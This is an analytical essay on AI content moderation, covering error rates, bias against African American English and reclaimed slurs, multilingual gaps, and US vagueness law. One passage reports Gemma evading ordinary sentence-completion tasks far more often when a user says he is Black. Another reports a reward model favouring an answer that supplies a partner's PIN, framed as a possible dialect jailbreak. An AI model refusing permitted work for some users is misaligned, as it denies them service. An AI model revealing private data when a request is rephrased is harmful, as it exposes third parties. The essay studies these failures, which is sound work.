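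Language models seem to find far more prohibited material than the systems they replace, but there is weaker evidence that they mistakenly remove less permitted material. None of these independent studies compared a model with working moderators on the same posts under ordinary conditions, so the main evidence that models moderate better than people comes from Meta's own tests.

### Why a low error rate still silences many people

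Most posts break no rule, so even a small error rate on permitted posts can produce many wrongful removals. Suppose users publish 1 billion posts and 1% of them, or 10 million, break the rules. A system removes 90% of the violations and 0.5% of the 990 million permitted posts. It makes 9 million correct removals and 4.95 million wrong ones, so about 35% of its removals are errors.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of posts that break the rules, $r$ the share of violations that the system catches and $f$ the share of permitted posts that it wrongly flags, then

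$$\text{share of removals that are errors} = \frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}$$

The system in the example classifies 99.4% of posts correctly. But a system that removed nothing would classify 99% correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor guide. The system's results also vary greatly with how common violations are. The last row of the table uses Tonneau and colleagues' estimate that 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

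| Posts that break the rules | Correct removals | Wrong removals | Share of removals that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 million | 4.5 million | 5% |
| 1% | 9 million | 4.95 million | 35% |
| 0.29% | 2.61 million | 4.99 million | 66% |

The Bluesky results show the same effect in real data. Among posts that resembled moderated ones, Gemini wrongly flagged more than a tenth of the harmless posts, yet 80% of its flags were correct because harmful posts were common. Among random posts, it wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the harmless ones, but only 55% of its flags were correct. A company that tests a model on an even mix of harmless and harmful posts will therefore see a higher share of correct flags than it will get in everyday traffic.

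Meta reported that in the third quarter of 2025 it wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 items on Facebook and Instagram, but that about one in ten of its removals was wrong. Users produced hundreds of billions of items in those three months, and a rate below one in 1,000 means fewer than 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items.

The risk also adds up for each person. At the example's rate of 0.5%, someone who publishes 200 permitted posts a year has a 63% chance of losing at least one if the errors fall at random, which they probably don't. When Tonneau and colleagues examined the classifiers' most confident mistakes, they found mainly coarse or aggressive language that targeted no protected group, as well as tweets that quoted hate without endorsing it. A person who swears a lot or regularly quotes the abuse they receive may therefore lose posts repeatedly, while most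 users never lose one.

### Letting models sort and people decide

The classifiers in Tonneau and colleagues' study were bad at deciding which tweets were hateful but good at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so a platform could use software to choose which posts human moderators review first.

The researchers simulated this, with moderators starting from the tweets that scored highest for both hate and early engagement. The number of moderators that Twitter reported would have prevented only about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets. Hiring enough moderators to prevent 80% of it would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue for tweets in English. For tweets in German, it would have cost about $21 million a year, less than half the maximum fine under the German law then in force. The estimates are based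 on a slower review process than platforms probably use, so the real cost may be lower.

The simulation can't show that a reviewer makes better decisions than GPT-5.1, because all decisions were judged against human labels. Even the trained annotators agreed only moderately about what was hateful. The researchers suggest having several people review each post independently, which would reduce individual lapses but cost more.

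Human review can still prevent many wrong removals, even when reviewers make mistakes. In the example of 1 billion posts, suppose that people check all 13.95 million flagged posts before removal. They clear four in five of the permitted posts and never clear a real violation. Wrong removals fall from 4.95 million to 990,000, or from 35% of all removals to about 10%. At ten seconds a post, the checking would take about 4,800 eight-hour shifts. Meta has been handing much of its human review work to language models.

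## Are some dialects and communities judged more harshly?

A moderation system's average error rate can hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose a system wrongly removes 2% of permitted posts in one dialect and 4% in another. Someone who writes 200 permitted posts a year will lose 4 on average if they write in the first dialect and 8 if they write in the second. If the second dialect makes up a tenth of all permitted posts, the overall error rate is 2.2%, which doesn't reveal the difference to the platform.

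Penalties can widen the gap. Suppose the platform suspends anyone who has six posts removed in a year, and errors are random within each dialect. It would suspend about 21% of people who write in the first dialect and 81% of those who write in the second, though none of them broke a rule. These numbers are invented, but researchers have measured twofold gaps, and some much larger ones, in real moderation software.

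### How a dialect comes to count as offensive

Most of this research concerns African American English (AAE), which has its own consistent grammar and pronunciation. More than 30 million people speak it, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). Many African Americans don't use it in every setting, and some of its speakers are not African American.

In 2019 Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In African American English (AAE), the second sentence means the same as the first and isn't rude. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) traces errors like this to the classifiers' training labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect misread friendly or neutral posts as offensive. A classifier trained on their labels learns to associate features of the dialect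 with offensiveness, and it can then give higher scores to other posts with those features even without being given the author's race.

Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary, trained a classifier on each collection, and counted how often it flagged tweets that the crowdworkers had considered inoffensive. Equal treatment, in the sense they used, requires

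$$P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{inoffensive, AAE}) = P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{inoffensive, white-aligned})$$

where white-aligned English is the vocabulary more typical of white Americans' tweets. Neither classifier came close.

| Training data and label | AAE tweets wrongly flagged | White-aligned tweets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger collection, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

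The first classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets overall, at 94.3% against 87.5%. This is probably because crowdworkers had marked most of the AAE tweets in that collection as offensive, so a classifier that flagged nearly all of them usually matched the labels. "Wrongly flagged" also means only that the classifier disagreed with the crowdworkers, so if they had marked harmless tweets as offensive, the true error rates were higher.

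An experiment tested whether drawing annotators' attention to dialect or race changed how they judged tweets. Three separate groups of workers rated the same 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third was prompted to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the first group's answers were that the tweet could offend someone. The figure was 33.1% in the group shown the dialect and 30.1% in the group prompted to consider race.

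The tweets were worded the same in every group, so the labels depended partly on what the workers knew or assumed about the speaker. The lower figures are not necessarily right, because three quarters of the workers were white and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that such prompts can also reinforce annotators' biases.

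Annotators' beliefs affect labels too. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a later study by Sap and others, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to these annotators' ratings than to those of others. Such labels can therefore lead a system to remove too much of what Black users write and too little of the abuse directed at them.

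The problem extends beyond two datasets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets, then ran them on tweets by people who mostly used AAE or mostly used white-aligned English. Every classifier flagged the AAE users' tweets more often in at least one category. One labelled 17% of the AAE users' tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the others.

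A difference in flag rates is weaker evidence of bias than a difference in error rates, because the two groups might have posted different amounts of abuse. To partly account for this, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word, such as a common sexist insult. The gaps mostly shrank but did not disappear.

A platform cannot remove such a gap between dialects by adjusting its threshold for flagging posts. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) scored 10,000 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 10,000 in standard English with toxic-bert, a widely used classifier built on an early language model. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English, and the classifier flagged more of the AAE tweets at almost any threshold. Ghimire assumed every tweet was harmless without checking, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

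### Language models and African American English

These experiments tested classifiers. The newer studies of dialect test LLMs, but on tasks other than moderation.

The best-known study is a 2024 *Nature* paper by Hofmann and others, who showed models the same content in African American English (AAE) and in standard English and asked them to judge the speaker, for example by suggesting a suitable job. As Haq and Saldías (2026) summarize the results in *Dialect vs Demographics*, the models expressed fairly positive stereotypes when a prompt named African Americans but judged speakers negatively when only the dialect suggested their race. The contrast was stronger in newer models trained with human feedback. Apparently, that training taught them not to insult a named group but left the association between the dialect and bad qualities in place.

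Post-training may add its own bias. Developers often use a reward model, which scores possible answers so that a chatbot can learn to produce the higher-scoring ones. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 reward models 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, then repeated the test after translating the prompts and answers into AAE with software. All 17 models picked the better answer less often in AAE, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In some cases, the model's mistake was to prefer a less cautious answer. For example, one reward model preferred an answer that declined to help when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but preferred one that supplied a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

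Whether reward models penalize the dialect itself is less clear. All 17 gave lower scores to the AAE version of the translated answers. But when Mire and colleagues tested 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, only six models scored standard English higher, while nine scored AAE higher and two showed no significant difference. AAE-speaking students had rated the translation software's output at about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have been penalizing awkward writing. The test on human-written texts is also flawed, because it gave the models answers without prompts, which is not how developers use them.

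To compare the effects of dialect and stated identity, Haq and Saldías asked two open models to complete sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user wrote in standard English and mentioned being a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, the user mentioned no identity but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. Only Google's Gemma 3 refused any requests, so the results on refusals describe one model. It had about 2,200 sentences to complete under each condition.

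Gemma evaded the task 630 times when the user said he was Black, usually by asking for the full prompt or something similar. It evaded 116 times when the instruction was in AAE, and 95 times when the instruction was in standard English and the user mentioned no identity. Stating an identity made the large difference, while AAE brought slightly more evasions than standard English did. These counts support a narrower conclusion than that of Haq and Saldías, who call the lower count for AAE a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets past the model's safety training. Explicit refusals were very rare, at 38 in the whole study, and the user who said he was white received the most.

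*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used a language model to translate 17,479 real tweets from African American English (AAE) into standard English. Six open models then labelled both versions as positive, negative or neutral. The labels differed for between 15% and 53% of the pairs, depending on the model. Some of this was inconsistency, because the two worst models often changed their answer even between two AAE versions of a tweet. When the researchers kept only tweets whose label was stable across AAE versions, the range was still 13% to 48%. These figures count any difference in label, so they don't show whether the models judged AAE more harshly.

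The models also tended to continue AAE in standard English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". This preference was strongest after double negatives such as "ain't nobody".

These studies make it plausible that LLMs moderate AAE more harshly, but none measured this. A model could favor standard English when completing a sentence and still correctly classify an AAE post as breaking no rule. To settle the question, researchers would need to have current models apply a platform's policy to many posts in both dialects, then compare the models' decisions with labels from people who speak those dialects.

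### The audit of reclaimed slurs

The evidence is more direct for reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves in a friendly, proud or neutral sense. The same word may be abusive when someone else uses it. Playful insults are hard to judge for a similar reason. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite a 2021 study in which an automated toxicity service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than white nationalists' accounts.

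Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the b-word, and an anti-gay slur that they call the f-word. Annotators from the targeted communities judged whether the slur in each post was reclaimed, assuming the author belonged to the group. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post if the author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author was an outsider.

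The researchers compared Perspective's score for each post with the share of annotators who wanted it reported. For posts with the n-word, the average difference was 0.14 when the author was an outsider and 0.42 when the author was Black. In effect, Perspective scored every post as if an outsider had written it. Every post with the n-word scored at least 0.40. One high-scoring post paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname, and another used the f-word, British slang for a cigarette, to talk about smoking 20 of them.

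Chance and Chang later used the same posts to audit Perspective's possible replacements. They tested how four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and four moderation systems classified slurs as reclaimed or derogatory. Some moderation systems return only a flag or a score, so the researchers counted a flag, or a score above a threshold, as "derogatory".

The systems agreed poorly with the majority of annotators. Across all three slurs, they scored between -0.10 and 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where only Llama 3.1 did better than chance, with a score of 0.04. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation tool did better than that, and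 only when they received extra definitions. Systems built for moderation did no better as a group than general-purpose models.

Four of the systems came with published policies or categories, so Chance and Chang could also check whether their decisions fitted them.

| System | Relevant part of its policy | Result on the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Forbids content that demeans or dehumanizes people for traits such as race | Flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at especially high rates |
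| OpenAI's moderation tool | Covers content that expresses, incites or promotes hate or harassment | Gave many reclaimed posts raised scores and many derogatory ones, especially with the b-word, scores near zero |
| ShieldGemma | Forbids racial slurs but allows positive references to a protected group | Flagged too many reclaimed uses |
| WildGuard | Lists toxic language and hate speech without defining them | Flagged every reclaimed post |

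A friendly use of a slur between members of a group does not demean anyone, so Llama Guard's flags look like errors under its own policy. ShieldGemma is harder to fault, because its policy is unclear about whether a reclaimed slur counts as a slur or as a positive reference. WildGuard's result is the most extreme, but its developers built it mainly to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

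### Could better prompts fix it?

Chance and Chang next gave the systems definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. F1 for detecting reclaimed use rose for GPT-4o, OpenAI's tool, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, and fell for Llama 3.1 and a model called WildChat. The test excluded Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard because this kind of prompt does not affect their outputs.

ShieldGemma's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its estimated probability of a violation fell for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The researchers conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart. That conclusion may be slightly too harsh, since the fall was about twice as large for reclaimed posts, but a platform that made this change would still miss more real abuse.

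The models' explanations changed more than their decisions. They began to repeat the definitions whichever verdict the models reached, and "reclamatory", a word from the new prompt, became one of the most characteristic terms in explanations of *derogatory* verdicts. Explanations for the three slurs also became more alike. For example, the models had described reclaimed uses of the b-word as playful or affectionate, but afterwards they wrote about "identity" and "camaraderie" for all three slurs.

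The new prompt also included an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the group. The annotators had answered under that assumption, but the original prompt left it out. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this information about the author, which platforms often don't have, rather than from the definitions.

A deeper problem with the audit is that the annotators barely agreed with one another. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues measured their agreement on whether a use was reclaimed with a statistic that uses the same scale as kappa. It was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and -0.03 for the n-word. The models' results follow the same order. A majority vote among people who agree no more than chance would predict is an unreliable standard for scoring the models, so the audit cannot show that they understand Black users' language worst. The results may partly reflect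 that isolated posts containing the n-word are the hardest for anyone to interpret.

The researchers regard the disagreement as meaningful rather than as noise. In interviews, annotators connected their views to their upbringing and experience, and two people could read the same joke in opposite ways because only one recognized a reference to Beyoncé. If the researchers are right, even a perfectly informed model would have to side with some members of a community against others. The annotators were a small group recruited through networks for AI researchers, and the researchers did not intend them to represent whole communities.

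### Languages other than English

Older moderation software could do very badly in Arabic. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, recall that documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen included a statistic on how often Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content made mistakes. According to press reports at the time, the algorithms had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. This presumably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, not that Meta had deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts.

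Sabadin and colleagues tested five newer open moderation systems in eleven languages, using sentences that native speakers had written or checked. Some sentences were harmless but resembled hate speech, such as a post quoting an insult in order to condemn it. Others were hateful but contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The table shows results for the two strongest systems, both language models tuned to detect harmful content.

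| Language | Harmless flagged, Qwen3Guard 8B | Harmless flagged, PolyGuard | Hate missed, Qwen3Guard 8B | Hate missed, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 61% | 9% | 1% |
| Italian | 26% | 59% | 11% | 1% |
| Mandarin | 23% | 61% | 24% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 69% | 63% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 57% | 77% | 40% |

Both systems wrongly flagged posts least often in Hindi, but this doesn't show that they treated Hindi speakers best, because they also flagged less of the hate in Hindi.

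The researchers emphasize that PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language and also missed a lot of hate there. The evidence is much stronger for the missed hate. Some gap between languages will appear by chance even if a system treats them all equally, and the researchers calculated how large a gap to expect. For both systems, the differences in wrongly flagged sentences were no larger than that, while the differences in missed hate were about three times as large. In this test, the language models mainly failed Arabic and Hindi speakers by not protecting them from hate.

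More capable models did not close the gap. The researchers measured how often a system scored a randomly chosen hateful sentence higher than a harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. The average in nine languages rose from 65% with a small version of Qwen3Guard to 81% with the larger one, but the rate rose only from 55% to 59% in Arabic and stayed at 54% in Hindi. Individual native speakers could judge the sentences, classifying them with a balanced accuracy of 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi.

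All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, a company that sells software for detecting harmful behaviour and would benefit from their argument that existing tools rely too much on vocabulary, though they published their code and results. The systems they tested were built to judge requests to chatbots, so a model given a platform's own hate-speech policy might do better. But none of the eleven languages is especially short of training data, and results could be worse in languages that are, such as Amharic or Tigrinya. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 Amnesty International report that Meta's systems failed to detect and respond properly to posts against Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia.

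### Does context help?

The main counterargument is that LLMs can use context that classifiers ignore, and there is good evidence for it. The classifier Perspective was among the weakest systems in Chance and Chang's audit. On the English sentences in Sabadin and colleagues' test, an older-style classifier ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones 52% of the time, barely better than chance, while the two best language models reached 84% and 87%. Progress on reclaimed slurs looks smaller. On a standard set of harmless reclaimed uses, four systems tested in 2021 got between 18% and 40% right, and the small version of Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, got 48% right.

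These figures probably understate what current models can do. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 are far behind the best models of late 2026, and the guard models are small. A stronger model might recognize the song lyric or the British word for cigarettes from the text alone.

But sometimes the text doesn't contain the deciding fact. If a friendly greeting with the n-word is acceptable from a Black author and not from a white one, a model can't judge it from the greeting alone. Platforms can add the author's profile to the prompt, as Meta's researchers did in their sample, which helps people who describe themselves there. Others have good reasons not to tell a company their race or sexuality, and a platform that guessed from their language would be relying on dialect again. There is also reason for caution about adding a user's identity to a prompt, because Haq and Saldías found that doing so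 made Gemma less helpful to Black users.

### Fewer wrongful removals without less protection

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce dialect bias. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* describes a method for correcting labels that used GPT-3 to translate tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If the translated tweet counted as harmless, the original received the same label. Another approach, in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020), trains a classifier to detect abuse while penalizing it for keeping information that reveals the dialect.

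*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tries a method that needs no retraining. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found the average difference between the lists for AAE and standard English, then added a multiple of it while the model ran, which pushed the model towards treating AAE as normal. Given an AAE context, the six models chose the AAE continuation 30% to 44% of the time before this change and 50% to 66% afterwards. Sentiment labels also became more consistent across the dialects, but even the best model still gave different labels to 14% of pairs. The method worked better than changing the prompt, although the researchers did not test it on moderation. It also requires access to the model's internal workings, so a platform that rents a closed model could not use it.

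The easiest way to reduce wrongful removals is to remove less, but the people who lose posts unfairly are often also the targets of abuse. Suppose the AAE speaker who loses 8 permitted posts a year also receives 50 abusive replies, of which the system removes 40. Raising the threshold for removal might reduce the lost posts to 4, but the system might then remove only 25 of the abusive replies. Some people would prefer this, and others would rather keep the stricter system. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, but a better model or better labels could reduce both.

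A platform that wants to know which it has achieved must measure both errors separately for each group. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 2% and 4%, it would have to check roughly 1,150 permitted posts in each dialect. This is a small job for a company that handles billions of posts, but finding reviewers who know the dialects may be harder.

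## Can people know in advance what a model will forbid?

Someone whose posts keep getting removed may not be able to tell from the platform's written rules what to change, because a model sometimes removes posts that the rules allow. American courts have dealt with a similar problem in unclear laws for about a century. Under the vagueness doctrine, a law is invalid if people cannot tell what it forbids or if enforcers can apply it at will.

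### What is wrong with a vague law

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). Richard Grayned joined a demonstration outside an Illinois high school and was convicted under a city ordinance against willfully making noise that disturbs a school session. The Court objected to vague laws for several reasons. As Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia summarizes, people need a reasonable chance to know what a law prohibits, and police, judges and juries need explicit standards so that they don't apply it arbitrarily. Vague laws that touch on speech also discourage lawful speech, because people "steer far wider of the unlawful zone", a phrase the Court repeated in a 1974 opinion.

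The Court still upheld the noise ordinance, even though its wording sounds vague. A school has a timetable and normal activities, and the Court interpreted the ordinance as covering only willful acts that disrupted them or were about to. A law can use general words if the setting gives them a fairly definite meaning.

Earlier that year, the U.S. Supreme Court had struck down a vagrancy ordinance in Jacksonville, Florida, partly because it gave the police "almost unfettered discretion". In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Court struck down a California law that let police demand "credible and reliable" identification from people who loitered or wandered the streets. Each officer decided what counted as credible, and police had detained or arrested Edward Lawson, a frequent walker, about 15 times in two years. This time the Court went further and said that guidelines for enforcers matter even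 more than notice to the public. By that reasoning, a perfectly predictable moderation system could still be objectionable if it applied standards that nobody with authority had chosen.

In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court reviewed a law that made it a crime to send minors "indecent" messages over the internet or to display "patently offensive" ones where minors could see them. The law defined neither term. The Court doubted that anyone could confidently post a serious discussion of birth control or prison rape when a wrong guess might mean two years in prison. It struck down these restrictions under the First Amendment, partly because the unclear terms would silence so much lawful speech.

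### Whom the doctrine binds

Facebook could adopt a rule against "indecent" posts because the Constitution restrains only state action, meaning conduct attributable to government. A company does not become a state actor just by hosting other people's speech. The Supreme Court ruled this way in 2019 in a case about a private company that ran public-access television channels in New York, and a federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to YouTube in 2020. A private decision can still count as state action, for example when the government compels it.

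The Constitution binds officials who use a chatbot to judge books or grants, but the Supreme Court tolerates more vagueness in some settings than in others. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), it accepted "decency and respect" as considerations in awarding arts grants, because a vague condition on a subsidy is less dangerous than a vague criminal law.

Platforms also have speech rights. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to limit how large platforms moderate, which led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). The Court sent both cases back for more analysis without deciding whether the laws were valid, and Goldman (2024), in the Cato Supreme Court Review, expected a final answer to take years. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that the First Amendment protects platforms when they create "expressive products", as Kosseff reports. So a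 user generally has no constitutional claim against a platform for unclear rules, while the platform may have one against a state that tries to change how it moderates.

The digital-rights group EPIC interprets the decision more narrowly in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*. It argues that the decision protects moderation based on a company's own guidelines, and that a government with a valid reason may regulate even that. The majority also left open whether the Constitution protects algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour, regardless of any content standards. Courts have since cited that passage in cases against Meta and TikTok, according to the Harvard JOLT Digest.

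### Justice Barrett's question

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about cases that might come out differently. She described a platform whose owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it simply to remove "hateful" content (quoted in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). She was unsure whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice if a large language model then determines what is hateful. Her doubts may matter in a later case because, as the blog points out, she was one of only five justices who joined the majority opinion in full.

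A critic on The Volokh Conspiracy complained that Justice Barrett was discussing issues that Moody v. NetChoice did not present. The complaint was fair in 2024, but platforms now use language models routinely, usually with more than a one-word instruction. People at Meta made many choices about what to remove when they wrote the company's long policy, whereas a small forum that types "remove hateful content" into a prompt has made very few.

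If courts protected only the more deliberate kind of moderation, platforms would have a legal reason to write detailed rules, which would indirectly benefit users. A platform that lost its First Amendment protection would become easier for a legislature to regulate, but its users would still have no constitutional right to clear rules.

### The human-rights test that Meta accepts

International law has a version of the vagueness doctrine. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with 173 parties, allows limits on expression only if they are "provided by law" and necessary for certain purposes. The UN committee that interprets the treaty says such a law must be precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and must not give enforcers unlimited discretion. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges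 that this law applies primarily to states.

Meta has agreed to let the Oversight Board judge its decisions on individual posts against human rights law, and those rulings bind the company. The Board therefore asks whether Meta's rules are clear enough, which an American court would not do. In a case about a slur in a post from a Colombian news outlet, Meta accepted the Board's recommendation to publish examples from its list of banned slurs, including words that are harmful only in some contexts.

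The Board's early work focused much more on the written rules than on the software. Keydar and colleagues describe one of its first cases, in which Facebook argued that it didn't matter whether a machine or a person had removed the post, and that the Board should consider the outcome of enforcement, "and not the method". But if a model doesn't follow the published rules closely, making those rules clearer will help users less than the Board hopes.

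### Detailed rules and flexible enforcement

Keydar, Mor, Shany and Abend argue that this is already happening. They start from lawyers' distinction between rules and standards, which most laws combine. A rule fixes in advance what is forbidden, such as driving above 50 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves the enforcer to judge each case. Rules make it easier to plan, but they can forbid harmless conduct and allow dangerous conduct. A standard lets the enforcer consider fog or an empty road, but drivers may learn only afterwards what speed was unreasonable.

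Facebook's hate-speech policy has become much more like a rule. It had about 50 words in 2011, 300 in May 2018 and 1,600 at the end of 2024, before Meta cut it to roughly 1,300 in its January 2025 reforms. It now lists animals that users may not compare particular groups to, and it includes exceptions, such as one for people who curse at a gender after a break-up.

The researchers argue that enforcement has moved in the opposite direction. Unlike a word list, a language model can flag an antisemitic code phrase that no written rule mentions. They call this "rules by the millions". The model has learned a vast number of small patterns that can each affect a verdict, and it combines them in a way that nobody can readily interpret. A user therefore reads a detailed rulebook, but a process that resembles case-by-case judgment decides what happens to their post.

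Researchers asked Google's Gemini whether it was hate speech to claim that Jews own nearly every major American television channel. Gemini classified the bare claim as hate speech, allowed it when it was attributed to the New York Times, and again classified it as hate speech when it was attributed to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. A thoughtful human judge might also consider the source, but the definition in the prompt did not mention sources, so a user who had read it could not have predicted the difference.

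This is weak evidence for the larger argument. The prompt defined hate speech with a one-sentence standard, so Gemini had no detailed rules to depart from. A proper test would give a model a long policy and measure how far it determined the model's decisions.

Majumdar and colleagues came close to this with the 177 rules in their version of Bluesky's policy. Two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, usually gave a post the same label. On posts that Bluesky had moderated, their agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and it was higher on other posts. For each model, 95% to 96% of verdicts also stayed the same when the researchers changed how much of the policy it received. This suggests that enforcement is fairly predictable most of the time, though easy posts probably account for much of the stability.

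The disagreements fit Keydar and colleagues' argument better. Gemma often labelled a post "rude" that Qwen labelled safe. In these cases Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions. The two researchers who reviewed the disagreements preferred the same decision in only 40% of these cases. Even a long policy left room for two defensible interpretations, and a user with a borderline post would have had to guess which would apply.

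Most deployed models keep the same learned patterns until the company retrains or replaces them. Keydar and colleagues also describe the model's small rules as constantly evolving, which is misleading for these models. A model's judgments can stay fairly stable for months and then change all at once.

### Does the wording of the policy matter?

Publishing a policy gives users little warning if models largely ignore it. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this with models that judge whether an AI agent has behaved safely, a task similar to moderation. They had four small commercial models judge the same records of agents' actions under both a strict and a lenient policy. Switching policies changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the model, nearly all in the expected direction.

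As in Palla and colleagues' test with playlist requests, wording that should not have mattered also changed some verdicts. Weng and colleagues rewrote the policy in ways that three annotators certified as equivalent, such as moving the exceptions to the front. Some rewrites changed up to 9.1 percentage points more verdicts than running the same prompt again did. The researchers' conclusion that the models cannot tell a real change of policy from a cosmetic one seems too strong, since the real changes had a much larger effect. A bigger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no extra changes under the equivalent rewrites, so this problem may shrink as platforms adopt better models.

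For now, models' sensitivity to wording limits what people can learn from a published policy. A platform might publish one version of its rules and put a reworded version in the model's prompt. Even if a lawyer would say both versions mean the same thing, the model could give some posts different verdicts under each.

### Would another model have decided differently?

Gomez and colleagues measured how much a verdict can depend on chance. They trained a classifier, built on an early language model, 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as the original. On 34% of the test statements, at least two versions disagreed about whether the statement was toxic. In a second experiment, with 16 versions of another classifier, the figure was 24%.

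The 34% is easy to misread, because a single dissenter among the 35 versions is enough to make a statement count as disputed. A user would care more about the chance that two versions picked at random disagree. If $k$ out of $M$ versions flag a statement, that chance is

$$\frac{2k(M-k)}{M(M-1)}$$

If one of the 35 versions disagrees with the rest about a statement, the chance that two versions picked at random will disagree about it is about 6%. Averaged over all the statements, the chance was 8.3%, so about one verdict in twelve would have changed if the company had deployed a different version. The statements came from four collections that researchers had designed to be difficult, and on three of them the original classifier was right only 58% to 68% of the time. But the versions sometimes disagreed even about statements on which human annotators had been unanimous.

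Gomez and colleagues compare the classifier to a judge who flips a coin. The comparison fits how a classifier is trained better than how it is used. Chance affects which version the company gets, but that version gives the same sentence the same verdict every time. Someone whose sentence is forbidden because of that chance has been treated arbitrarily, but could have learned the verdict beforehand by testing the sentence.

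Differences between companies' products can be much larger. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million sentences built from templates that combined insults or compliments with the names of 125 groups. They deliberately gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, so the experiment resembles Justice Barrett's hypothetical.

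On a scale from 0 to 1, Perspective gave hateful sentences an average score of 0.51, while Mistral's moderation tool gave them 0.94. For hateful sentences about "woke people", OpenAI's moderation tool averaged 0.42 and Mistral's again averaged 0.94. Some gaps were even wider for compliments. When the sentences praised "alt-right members", Mistral's tool averaged 0.96 and GPT-4o averaged 0.

The verdicts would probably differ less often than these scores suggest. The threshold for flagging a sentence seemed to be about 0.40 for OpenAI's tool and 0.63 for Mistral's, so OpenAI's tool would flag a sentence it scored at 0.42. Real posts also contain more clues than a template does. Still, a platform that asks only for the removal of hate leaves much of the definition of hate to whichever company supplies the model.

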